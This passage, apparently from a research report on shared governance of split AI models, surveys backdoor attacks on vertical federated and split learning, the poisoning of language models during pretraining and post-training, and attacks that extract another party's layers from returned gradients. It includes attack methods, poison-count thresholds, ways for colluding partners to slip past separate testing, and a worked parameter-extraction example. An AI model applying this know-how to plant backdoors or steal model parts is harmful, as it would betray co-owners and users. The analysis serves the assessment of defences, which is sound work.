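| BadVFL | CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 10% | 78% | 70% | 74% |
| BadVFL | CINIC-10 | 10% | 74% | 69% | 73% |
| BadVFL | Criteo (advertising clicks) | 10% | 79% | 67% | 71% |

VILLAIN had little effect on clean accuracy, and some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. BadVFL lowered clean accuracy by about four percentage points, which partners might notice if they knew what accuracy to expect. The size of the drop depended on how much of the target class the attacker poisoned. On CIFAR-10, poisoning half of it raised the success rate to 93% but cut clean accuracy to 70%, while poisoning 1% left accuracy unchanged and still succeeded 61% of the time. The attacker could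 also choose two classes that already looked alike, such as cats and dogs. With that pair and 5% of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded 84% of the time and accuracy stayed at 81%.

### The defences that each attack faced

Bai and colleagues first tried to stop the attacker from learning labels. The server added random noise to the gradients, sent only the largest of them, or did both. These measures worked only when they also damaged the model. On CIFAR-10, noise strong enough to lower label-inference accuracy to 68% also cut clean accuracy to 54%.

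They then tried defences against the backdoor itself. Pruning, which removes neurons that may support the backdoor, lowered the attack success rate only at levels that also harmed ordinary performance. A method meant to reconstruct the trigger from the server's model never raised an alarm. Another, meant to flag examples that the model learns suspiciously fast, never exceeded about 7% detection accuracy. Smoothing the incoming activations, a defence designed to counter VILLAIN, left the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 at 96% even at its strongest setting, while clean accuracy fell to 68%.

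BadVFL was somewhat easier to limit. Naseri and colleagues found that adding noise for privacy and looking for anomalous activations both reduced its success, but neither was a complete defense. Neural Cleanse, which searches for triggers in a model's inputs, did not help because the server can apply it only to the activations, where a small patch of pixels no longer stands out.

In both cases, the people who designed the attack also ran the tests, and most of the defences were designed for undivided networks. The results are good evidence that a label holder can't adopt a standard defence unchanged, but weaker evidence about defences built for divided networks.

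### How far an attacker can rely on label inference

*Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026), which describes a backdoor without a trigger, also calls label inference a prerequisite for targeted backdoors in vertical federated learning. If attackers can't infer labels reliably, VILLAIN and BadVFL are less of a threat.

When Bai and colleagues combined VILLAIN's trigger with several label-inference methods on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more often with the more accurate methods. A method that was right 19% of the time led to a 17% attack success rate. Methods that were right 68% and 76% of the time led to rates of 79% and 85%, and VILLAIN's own method, which was right 96% of the time, led to 99%. A conventional trigger, which overwrites part of the activations with a fixed pattern, succeeded only 24% of the time even with VILLAIN's label inference. The attack therefore needs a suitable trigger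 and reasonably accurate, though not perfect, labels.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, argue that earlier work overstated what attackers can infer. Many attacks rely on a trained input part producing similar activations for examples with the same label. If it does, an attacker can cluster the activations, or use a few labelled examples to turn its input part into a classifier, a method called model completion. Liu and colleagues contend that the input part mostly learns the visible features of an example, while the output part learns how those features relate to the labels. On this account, both methods work only because features and labels happen to match in standard datasets.

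To test this, they replaced the labels with ones that matched the features less closely, such as whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The model still learned the new task, but the classifier method's reported accuracy on MNIST fell from 93.9% to 18.7%.

Much of this drop seems to come from the way the paper scores accuracy. A random guess is right 10% of the time for ten digits and 50% of the time for odd or even. To make the tasks comparable, the paper divides accuracy by the new task's guessing rate and multiplies it by the old task's. On that scale, a perfect attacker would score 20% on the odd-or-even task. If the reported figure follows this formula, 18.7% means the attacker inferred about 93% of the labels correctly, almost exactly as before. The evidence is better for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where clustering's accuracy fell from about twice the guessing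 rate to slightly below it.

The paper also offers a proof that each successive layer's output contains more information about the labels. The proof assumes that the input adds nothing once a layer's output is known, which is true of the model's own predictions but not of the true labels in general. A layer computes its output from its input, so the output can't contain information about the true label that the input lacked. An input part that sees only some of the features may still have less information about the label than an output part that combines them all, but this is a narrower claim.

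Two other results don't depend on the scoring or the proof. Both methods were weak on harder images, even with the original labels. On CIFAR-10, clustering inferred 19% of labels correctly and the classifier method 30%, compared with 10% for guessing. Moving the cut earlier in the network, which gives the label holder more of the layers, also reduced what attackers could infer. Shifting it by three layers lowered the classifier method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 29% and barely affected the model's accuracy. Governance partners could also move the cut earlier, but the party with the input part would then hold less of the model, and the others might find its part easier to replace.

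These results are harder to apply to VILLAIN. Its swapping test measures how the output part reacts to a false set of activations, so it draws on the layers where Liu and colleagues say the label information is. Their main experiments tested clustering and the classifier method, not swapping. They also tried sorting examples by their gradients, which did little better than guessing even on MNIST, but VILLAIN compares two gradients for the same example. The accuracy figures also measure different things. Bai and colleagues counted how many of the examples assigned to one class belonged there, while Liu and colleagues counted correct labels across every class.

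BadVFL uses the kind of classifier that Liu and colleagues criticise, but its backdoor worked even when the attacker inferred most labels incorrectly. With labelled images from only 40% of the CIFAR-10 classes, the attacker inferred 34% of all labels correctly, and the backdoor succeeded 84% of the time. This is probably because the attacker needs to recognise only the source and target classes.

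Later attacks need even less knowledge of the labels. *A Practical Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information* reports success rates above 97% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 when the attacker knew 0.1% of the target labels. In *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Shen, Huang and colleagues object that attackers would not normally have any extra knowledge of labels, and present an attack meant to work without it.

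Keeping labels secret makes a backdoor harder to plant but does not reliably prevent one. Governance partners who agree on a list of labelled examples in advance cannot keep the labels secret from each other.

### A backdoor added after training

The party that holds the middle layers of a U-shaped model sees neither inputs nor labels. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tested two attacks by a server that had no access to the client's side and concluded that split learning was highly resistant to them. That server received the labels, so one might expect a server without them to be even weaker.

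Later work has made this conclusion hard to defend. In *Chronic Poisoning*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had the server shape the client's layers through the gradients it sent back. They reported success rates above 90% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. A client might detect this by checking the gradients for anything unusual.

*Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) avoids that risk by not interfering with training. The server in its U-shaped system behaves honestly throughout training and records the activations it receives. It also has a public dataset of the same kind as the client's, about a tenth of the size. After training, the server builds a substitute for the client's first layers and uses it to work out what activations a trigger would produce. It then groups the recorded activations into clusters and picks a point that represents the target class. It retrains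 its own layers to send the trigger's activations to that point, using the other recorded activations to preserve normal performance.

Pu and colleagues tested Dullahan on three datasets and three types of model and reported a considerable success rate with little effect on the main task. Checking the gradients during training would not reveal the attack, because the server changes nothing until training ends. Dullahan also poisons no training data, so an accurate record of every example the client used would not reveal the backdoor. Dullahan's attacker already owns the layers it changes, whereas attackers using VILLAIN or BadVFL have to influence the server's layers from outside.

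### Inputs that leave the other parties with no influence

Pang and colleagues describe dominating inputs, which let one party decide the answer of an honestly trained model. An attacker who can use one may not need a backdoor. A dominating input from the financial technology firm would produce the same credit decision when combined with nearly any borrower's bank record. An ordinary adversarial example changes the answer for one particular combination of inputs, and would probably fail if the bank's data on the borrower were different.

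Logistic regression, one of the two types of joint model that Pang and colleagues analysed, shows why such inputs exist. The model adds the parties' contributions and converts the total, s, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the bank's contribution ranges from −3 for its worst customers to 3 for its best. If the firm contributes 0, the score ranges from about 0.05 to 0.95 and the bank decides the outcome. If the firm contributes 10, the total lies between 7 and 13 and the score is always above 0.999. The curve is so flat in that range that the bank's data barely change the score.

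Pang and colleagues proved that dominating inputs exist for this model and for split neural networks, for any limit on the remaining variation in the output. A simple defence is to reject extreme values. In the example above, if the firm could contribute no more than 3, the bank could still bring the score down to 0.5. But Pang and colleagues also proved a version of this result for inputs that stay within the normal variation of the attacker's data, which are harder to tell from honest inputs.

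The attacker needed to know little about the other party to find a dominating input. It recruited a few accomplices, customers who told it what data the other party held on them. It then watched the joint predictions for these customers and adjusted its own input until the other party's data no longer affected the predictions. On MNIST, 20 samples of the other party's data were enough to dominate 95% of that party's test inputs. A variant of the attack needed only the range of the other party's values. A separate testing tool, which the parties would run together to look for weaknesses, found 2,320 dominating inputs in 92 hours across three types of system.

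This defeats shared control without breaking the protocol's rules. A log would record that both parties consented to each use and took part in it. But the bank agreed to the arrangement so that its knowledge of a borrower's debts would influence the predictions, and that knowledge has no influence on these ones. The bank's veto is only limited help because the bank can only refuse whole predictions and can't tell which ones the firm has already determined.

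VILLAIN has much the same effect as the attack of Pang and colleagues, but the attacker creates a weakness during training instead of searching for one in the finished model. In the two-party tests, the attacker controlled half of each image and an honest party supplied the other half, yet on CIFAR-10 the trigger led to the target answer for 98.7% of images.

### What carries over to shared governance

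Nearly all of these experiments used small images or tables and models that choose from a fixed list of answers. The output part in VILLAIN had three to seven layers, far fewer than a partner would hold in a large language model. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) discusses backdoors as a risk for language models, but the attacks it describes include the one by Yu and colleagues, which they tested on small images. It is therefore uncertain whether the success rates would hold for large language models.

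VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 also depended on the number of parties. It was 99% with two or four participants but fell to 24% with 16, because each party supplied only a sixteenth of the activations and label inference became less accurate. According to Pang and colleagues, most real vertical systems have two parties and the largest have four. A governance consortium might be similar in size. Its members could also collude, and *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) found that collusion affected how well such attacks worked.

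Dilution would not protect Bob in the two-party protocol, where Alice supplies the whole input. She would probably find the labels easier to infer than VILLAIN's attacker did, since Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of one older method to its need for all the features. Dominance means little in this protocol because Bob contributes no data for Alice to override, and a party that supplies the entire input will always strongly influence the output.

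Most of the attacks assume that the attacker still takes part when the model is in use. Shared governance guarantees this, because nobody can run the model without every party, but it would be a strong assumption for an outside data supplier. The attacker in VILLAIN could trigger the backdoor whenever its own layers ran, and would lose that ability if it left the consortium. Bai and colleagues also tested triggers in the raw data, which anyone able to submit an input could use. A very small trigger worked 99.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the larger images in ImageNette needed a much bigger one.

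An agreed list of training examples would help against some of these attacks. BadVFL's altered images would not match the list, so an auditor could detect them. But VILLAIN's attacker could pass the same audit, because all its raw data can be genuine and the trigger appears only in the activations it sends.

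## How many injected examples an attacker needs

A partner in a large consortium may supply only a small share of the training data, but that can be enough to insert a backdoor into a language model. In recent experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the dataset, and a simple backdoor needed few of them. The other partners' clean data will therefore probably do little to dilute the attack, even in larger models, which train on more text.

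### The same number of documents at every size

Earlier experiments usually gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute fixed the number of documents instead. They pretrained models, meaning they trained them from scratch on general text, at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

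The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The measure of success was the rise in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

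Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples it took to backdoor an 8-billion-parameter model.

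They suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a mathematical account based on a single artificial neuron. If the neuron can't learn new features, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack is proportional to π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share of the data. If it can, training turns it into a detector for the trigger, and the strength needed is proportional to π^(−1/4). If the clean data grow 20-fold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger must be about 4.5 times as strong without feature learning, but only 2.1 times as strong with it. This helps explain why dilution has so little effect, although the formula still predicts some, and a language model is far more complicated than one neuron.

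### What a percentage cap can and cannot limit

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the text normally used to train the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

If a consortium training the larger model let each party supply up to 1% of the text, each party could contribute 2.6 billion tokens, about 6,200 times what the attack required. A cap low enough to prevent the attack would require more than 600,000 equal contributors. A percentage cap also becomes looser as the dataset grows, because the same percentage covers more documents. To prevent backdoors, a rule would have to limit each source to a very small number of documents.

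Percentage caps do limit general damage to the model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share ε of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Under standard smoothness assumptions, a would equal 2, so halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, but the damage still shrank with the share. A percentage cap therefore protects the model's overall quality, which a governance partner has little reason to attack, since it wants to use the model too.

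### Harder behaviours need more examples

The figure of 250 is not a universal constant. Anthropic's announcement of the study limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour, in which a tool-using model takes a hidden extra action. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but the number needed was several times larger than for gibberish. Chance also mattered near the threshold. Four runs with the same data ended with almost identical losses, but their attack success rates ranged from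 23% to 99.7%.

Some fine-tuning attacks need far fewer. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied backdoors in small add-ons to a language model. A reliable backdoor needed at least 23 poisoned examples on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at most 15 on one with 7 billion.

An attacker can also need more examples when the trigger is more complex. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers that work only when several separate strings all appear in the input. After 10,000 poisoned examples, some training runs had not learned the backdoor well enough when the trigger had nine strings, and most had not when it had ten.

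Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried an even harder attack, which was to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. An agent is a model trained to carry out requests by running commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text, so the backdoor had to survive all the later training that turns a model into an agent. With 250 poisoned documents the attack never worked, and with 2,500 it worked on at most 1.4% of test prompts. These documents were shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, so 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had been enough to make models produce gibberish.

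It is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed for this behaviour stays constant as models grow. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the final success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each rate comes from a single run, and there is no clear pattern across model sizes.

The attack became much more effective when 0.1% of the text, about 100 million tokens, was poisoned. That is a lot for an outsider to plant on the web but not for a governance partner. A party that supplied a tenth of the pretraining text would need to poison only 1% of its contribution.

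### Parties that look harmless when tested separately

Different partners may supply the data for different stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs directly. Another method trains a reward model to score answers, then uses an algorithm called PPO to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers.

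Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attacks that poison more than one of these stages. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a certain phrase. The fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave a success rate above 90% straight after fine-tuning. Clean preference training then reduced the success rate to almost zero.

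With DPO, the combined attack was somewhat stronger than an attack on either stage alone. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

- poisoning up to 4% of the refusals and none of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 0%
- poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs and none of the refusals gave 92.8%
- poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%

Sanderson and colleagues treat the last two as equal budgets of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets. Half a percent of the refusals is only about 22 examples, so the two budgets don't contain the same number of poisoned examples.

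The results with PPO are better evidence that weak attacks can combine. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data, or only 5% of the preference pairs used to train the reward model, had almost no effect by the end of training. Doing both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest one. Clean preference training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it, and the poisoned reward model brought it back.

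Suppose one partner supplies the fine-tuning examples and another supplies the preference pairs. If the consortium tested each contribution by combining it with clean data for the other stage, both could pass, and the finished model could still have a backdoor. The consortium would need to test the model trained on all the contributions together.

However, the two partners would have to agree on a trigger. In all the strong results, a single attacker used the same phrase at both stages. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated independent attackers with different triggers, the attacks did not reinforce each other. In the DPO version, a prompt containing both triggers had about the same effect as one containing only the later attacker's trigger. In the PPO version, neither trigger had much effect. The experiments therefore suggest that the main danger is collusion, or one party supplying several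 stages under different names.

A clean training stage between two poisoned ones can also help. When clean DPO came between poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned reward model, it suppressed the backdoor so thoroughly that the reward model could not restore it. A consortium might therefore assign consecutive stages to partners that are unlikely to collude.

Colluding partners could also divide the poisoned documents within a single stage. If five partners each supplied 50 of the 250 gibberish documents, each would contribute fewer than the 100 that failed when used alone. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but a training step works the same way whoever supplied the document. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* cites a similar result from federated learning, in which many clients train one model on their own data. Backdoors in language models succeeded more than 85% of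 the time when less than 10% of the data was poisoned and spread across clients, and they evaded defences designed to find a malicious client.

### What later clean training removes

Experiments give mixed results on whether honest partners' own training erases a backdoor. The figures below for Hu and colleagues are for their largest model, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned.

| Backdoor | Later clean training | What remained |
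|---|---|---|
| Switching to German, planted in pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | At least 1,700 more steps of pretraining | Success fell slowly, at a speed that varied with the way the poisoned examples entered training |
| Complying with harmful requests, planted in fine-tuning (Sanderson and colleagues) | DPO or PPO | Almost no success, unless later data were poisoned too |
| Running a command, planted in pretraining, with a trigger that occurs naturally in requests (Hu and colleagues) | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | Success on 92.7% of prompts within 32 attempts |
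| The same behaviour, with a rare string as the trigger (Hu and colleagues) | The same | Success on 10.5% of prompts within 32 attempts |
| Complying with harmful requests, planted through one pipeline stage (Ersoy and colleagues) | Safety training | Success on over 60% of prompts |

DPO nearly eliminated the backdoor in the experiments of Sanderson and colleagues but had almost no effect in those of Hu and colleagues, although both used preference data from the same collection. This is probably because the data trains a model to avoid harmful answers, which directly counters a backdoor that produces such answers but has little to do with one that adds a command to a routine computing task. If so, safety training removes only the behaviours its data covers, and a partner that knew the training plan could choose a behaviour the data doesn't cover. Hu and colleagues also created their backdoor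 with far more poisoned data, which may explain part of the difference.

Early tests can also miss a backdoor. In most of the runs by Hu and colleagues, the attack rarely worked right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of requests to an agent. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor began to work. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so partners who measured only ability would not have noticed the backdoor.

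The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded 50.9% of the time with the natural trigger and 1.8% with the rare string. The 32-attempt rate with the natural trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they have not tested any.

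### What should change when the model is split

None of the data-poisoning experiments above divided a language model's layers between parties. Whether their results apply to shared governance depends on how splitting the model changes a training step.

If Alice and Bob follow the protocol, they compute the same gradients that a single owner would, as in the two-parameter model that learned from an injected example. An honest Bob therefore updates his layers to fit a bad example, just as a single owner would. With the same starting weights, data and training settings, the split and whole models should learn the same backdoor from the same number of documents.

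Some practical details could break this equivalence. Many developers cap the length of the gradient over all the parameters at once, so that no single batch changes the model too much. To do the same, the parties would have to exchange the lengths of their own gradients. If they capped their gradients separately instead, the updates would change. Compressing the numbers that cross the cut, or adding noise to them, would also change the updates. These differences might raise or lower the number of documents needed, but they give no reason to expect a large change.

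Splitting the network does limit what the attacker can calculate. For gradient matching, Alice would have to design her examples on a substitute model, as Geiping and colleagues did with image classifiers, and hope that they also work on the split network. One attack described in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* similarly uses a shadow model, trained on similar data, to try out the backdoor first.

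Alice could instead use generic poisoned examples, which require no knowledge of the model. Souly and colleagues made their gibberish documents from ordinary text, a trigger and random tokens. Hu and colleagues assumed the attacker did not know the architecture, the tokenizer (which divides text into tokens) or the format of the later training. Neither attack needs the weights that splitting would withhold. Splitting would also stop Alice from testing her documents on the real model in private, so she might not know how many to inject. She could add more to compensate, since even 500 documents are a tiny share of a large dataset.

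Bob may have one advantage with a split language model that he lacked with Alice's photographs. The labels come from the text itself, so if Bob holds them, he can read every document that Alice claims to use. In a U-shaped split, the party with the middle layers sees none of this text.

There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that plants a backdoor in a split language model by injecting text. The closest is the middle-stage attack by Ersoy and colleagues, which they tested on a 1-billion-parameter model split into four stages. The attacker altered the weights of its own stage directly and injected no examples, so the results show that a backdoor can persist in a split language model, but not how many injected examples an attacker would need to plant one.

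The attacker also needed a complete copy of the public model from which fine-tuning began. It used this copy to prepare the backdoor in advance, changing only its own stage. Partners would deny an attacker such a copy if they trained a model from scratch and kept their parts secret. If they started from a public model instead, the attacker could use the public version, which might be close enough to their secret parts to serve as a good substitute.

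## Using injected examples to extract what the other parties hold

A party that can rebuild the missing part of a model can run its copy in private or train it further without the other parties' consent, and they may never find out. Splitting therefore protects shared control only as long as rebuilding is impractical. Injected examples might make rebuilding easier, because each training step returns a gradient that depends on the other parties' layers.

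### The cost of completing a model

Martic and colleagues called this task model completion. They gave the attacker all the training data and defined the hardness of the task as the cost of retraining relative to the cost of the original training:

MC-hardness_T(α) = inf_T′ E[ C′_T′(ℓ*_α) / C_T(ℓ*_α) ]

Here T is the original training procedure, and C_T(ℓ) is the number of steps it needs to reach a test loss of ℓ. T′ is a retraining procedure available to the attacker, and C′_T′(ℓ) is the number of steps it needs to reach the same loss when it starts from the known parameters and random values for the missing ones. E averages over the randomness in training, and inf selects the fastest procedure. A hardness near 0 means that replacing the missing part takes almost no training. A hardness of 1 means that the known parameters save the attacker no steps compared with training a new model from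 scratch, which is always an option.

The number α sets how much of the performance the attacker wants back:

ℓ*_α = α·ℓ* + (1 − α)·L(θ₀)

where ℓ* is the best loss in the original training and L(θ₀) is the loss of the untrained model. If training cut a classifier's error from 100% to 40%, then α = 1 stands for an error of 40% and α = 0.5 for an error of 70%. The formula compares the attacker's cost with the original cost of reaching the same level, not with the cost of the whole training run.

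Martic and colleagues tested two image classifiers trained on ImageNet (AlexNet and the 50-layer ResNet50) and several reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards for their actions. They reset one layer or block at a time. The table gives the range across those layers or blocks, using the median run and the fastest retraining procedure they tried.

| Model | Hardness of full recovery (α = 1) | Hardness at α = 0.8 |
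|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.39–0.44 | 0.08–0.22 |
| ResNet50 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.01–0.08 |
| A3C, an agent for Atari games | 0.11–0.66 | 0.05–0.57 |
| Rainbow, another Atari agent, without its past experience | 0.70–0.71 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Rainbow, with its past experience | 0.39–0.52 | 0.26–0.35 |

The figure of about 40% is for full recovery of an image classifier, and an attacker who accepted somewhat less than full recovery needed far fewer resources. The number of missing parameters hardly mattered. In A3C, the position of the missing layer had a large effect, and the first layer was the hardest to replace.

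Rainbow stores its last million steps of play and learns from them repeatedly. When Martic and colleagues deleted these stored steps along with a layer, the damaged agent had to explore its games again and recovered much more slowly. A governance partner that kept a log of the trained agent's behaviour would therefore save between a quarter and almost half of the training needed to complete the agent.

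The 40% figure may reflect the retraining schedule as much as the missing layers. Developers usually lower the learning rate in stages, and performance tends to improve sharply at each one. For AlexNet, the first reduction came after 60,000 batches in the original training and after 30,000 in retraining. Hardness at α = 0.9 was exactly the ratio of those two numbers, 0.5, for every layer in every run. In ResNet50's retraining, the learning rate fell after 20,000 batches, a third of the original run's length, and full recovery took just over a third as much training as the original run, whichever part was missing. An attacker with a shorter schedule might have finished sooner. Martic and colleagues present all their figures as upper bounds and expect that much faster procedures exist.

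### What a returned gradient gives away

An attacker who is still taking part in training can retrain on old data, and can also submit chosen examples and study the gradients that come back.

Suppose Bob holds a single layer with two parameters, w = (3, −1). Alice sends him two activations, h, and he predicts w·h. This time the loss is the whole squared error, (w·h − y)², and Alice supplies the label y. Bob returns

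∂L/∂h = 2(w·h − y)·w

This is a multiple of the parameters Alice wants, but she doesn't know the multiplier because she doesn't see Bob's prediction. She can remove it by sending the same activations twice with different labels. If she sends h = (1, 2), Bob predicts 3 − 2 = 1. With the label 0, the error is 1 and the gradient is (6, −2). With the label 1, the error is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0). The unknown prediction cancels when she subtracts the second gradient from the first:

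(6, −2) − (0, 0) = 2(1 − 0)·w

Halving the result gives her (3, −1), which is everything Bob holds.

If Bob supplied the labels, Alice could instead send two different sets of activations for the same example. With a label of 0, Bob would return the gradient (6, −2) for (1, 2) and (24, −8) for (2, 2). Alice could work out that w is either (3, −1) or (−3, 1), but she could not tell which from the gradients alone.

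The method works only if Bob's parameters are the same for both queries. If he updates them after the first query with a learning rate of 0.01, they become (2.98, −1.04), the second gradient is about (−0.60, 0.21), and Alice's estimate is (3.30, −1.10). With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate would be (5.8, −2.4), roughly twice the true values. She could avoid the error here by putting both queries in one batch, because Bob computes the gradients for a whole batch before updating. But a deep network would require far more queries than fit in a batch.

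The algebra also gets much harder as networks get deeper. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier theoretical work on two-layer networks. In these networks, gradients alone reveal the sizes of certain products of the two layers' weights, but finding their signs requires the network's predictions. For deeper networks, Li and colleagues gave up on exact recovery and trained a substitute that behaves like the missing part.

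### Five ways to build a substitute

Li and colleagues studied split federated learning, in which many clients each run a copy of the input part and regularly average their copies. The clients send activations and labels to a server, which holds the output part and returns gradients but never predictions. The attacker is one of the clients, and it knows the whole input part and the architecture of the server's part, but not the server's parameters. Each of their five attacks joins the known input part to a new, randomly initialised output part and trains the combined network. The attacks differ in the data the attacker has and in how it uses the gradients.

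*Craft-ME* needs no real data. The attacker starts with random noise, assigns it a label such as "cat", and uses the returned gradient to adjust the noise to reduce the loss. After 20 or 50 rounds, the server's layers classify the noise as a cat. The attacker makes many such inputs for every class and trains the substitute on them.

*GAN-ME* also begins with noise, but the attacker trains a second network, called a generator, to produce inputs that give a low loss for any requested label. The attacker keeps training the generator during the attack, so the generator can adjust as the server's part changes.

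For *GM-ME*, the attacker has similar real images from other classes. It submits each image with several labels, as Alice did with her activations, and trains the substitute to return the same gradients as the server.

In *Train-ME*, the attacker has some of the real training examples with their correct labels, trains the substitute on them in the ordinary way, and sends no queries.

*SoftTrain-ME* uses the same real examples but makes more queries, submitting each image with its correct label and then with every wrong one. The attacker then compares the directions of the gradients. If the gradients for "cat" and "dog" point in similar directions, the server's part of the network probably represents the image as somewhat dog-like, and the attacker trains the substitute to do the same.

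The main tests used VGG-11, an 11-layer image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The server held the last 2, 5 or 8 layers. In the fine-tuning tests, the server's part was already trained and hardly changed, and the attacker could send 100,000 queries. In the other tests, the attacker and ten honest clients trained the model from scratch. The original model was 91.9% accurate, and random guessing would be 10% accurate. The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's copy.

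| Attack | Attacker's data | Fine-tuning: 2 layers withheld | 5 layers | 8 layers | From scratch: 2 layers withheld | 5 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | Noise | 91.6% | 83.5% | 35.5% | 86.0% | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| GAN-ME | Noise | 91.9% | 84.9% | 18.8% | 86.0% | 40.0% | 17.5% |
| GM-ME | Similar images | 92.0% | 80.3% | 12.5% | 53.1% | 12.1% | 10.9% |
| Train-ME | Real examples | 92.1% | 90.8% | 70.3% | 90.6% | 89.9% | 78.6% |
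| SoftTrain-ME | Real examples | 92.0% | 90.5% | 71.3% | 90.3% | 87.0% | 56.8% |
| Training a whole new network | Real examples | 49.6% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

An attacker using only noise made a copy as good as the original when two layers were withheld from a model in fine-tuning. When eight layers were withheld, every copy made without real training data was poor.

Attacks that used real examples can't be compared directly across the two halves of the table, because the attacker had 1,000 real examples in fine-tuning but 5,000 in training from scratch. This difference is why Train-ME seems to do better against the moving target when eight layers are missing. The last row helps correct for it. Knowing the three input layers raised the attacker's accuracy by about 21 points when it had 1,000 examples, but by only 6 points when it had 5,000.

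### Why a changing model spoils the queries

Attacks without real training data did much worse when the model was being trained from scratch. The server's parameters kept changing during training, so gradients from different times described different models, as in Alice's second calculation. An input that gave a low loss in one epoch could give a high loss in the finished model.

Li and colleagues therefore started the attacks late, at epoch 160 of 200, when the learning rate was lower and the model had nearly settled. This helped Craft-ME and GAN-ME somewhat. GM-ME was so sensitive that it achieved meaningful accuracy only with gradients from about the last ten training steps. More malicious clients also helped, because they made the server's gradients more consistent.

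The queries lowered the finished model's accuracy by two to three percentage points, so the attacker got an imperfect copy of a worse model. The server can't distinguish a query from an ordinary example, so it updates its layers after each one, even when the query is noise labelled "cat" or a real image of a cat labelled "truck".

This explains the odd result for SoftTrain-ME with eight layers withheld. The gradients had become so misleading that using them made its copy less accurate. The copy reached 56.8%, while an attacker who ignored the shared model and trained a new network on the same examples would have reached 72.6%.

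Fine-tuning gives the attacker a much better opportunity because the parties start with a trained model and change it slowly or freeze parts of it. A consortium that trains a model once and then fine-tunes it for years would be exposed in this way most of the time.

### Why the best attack often needs no queries

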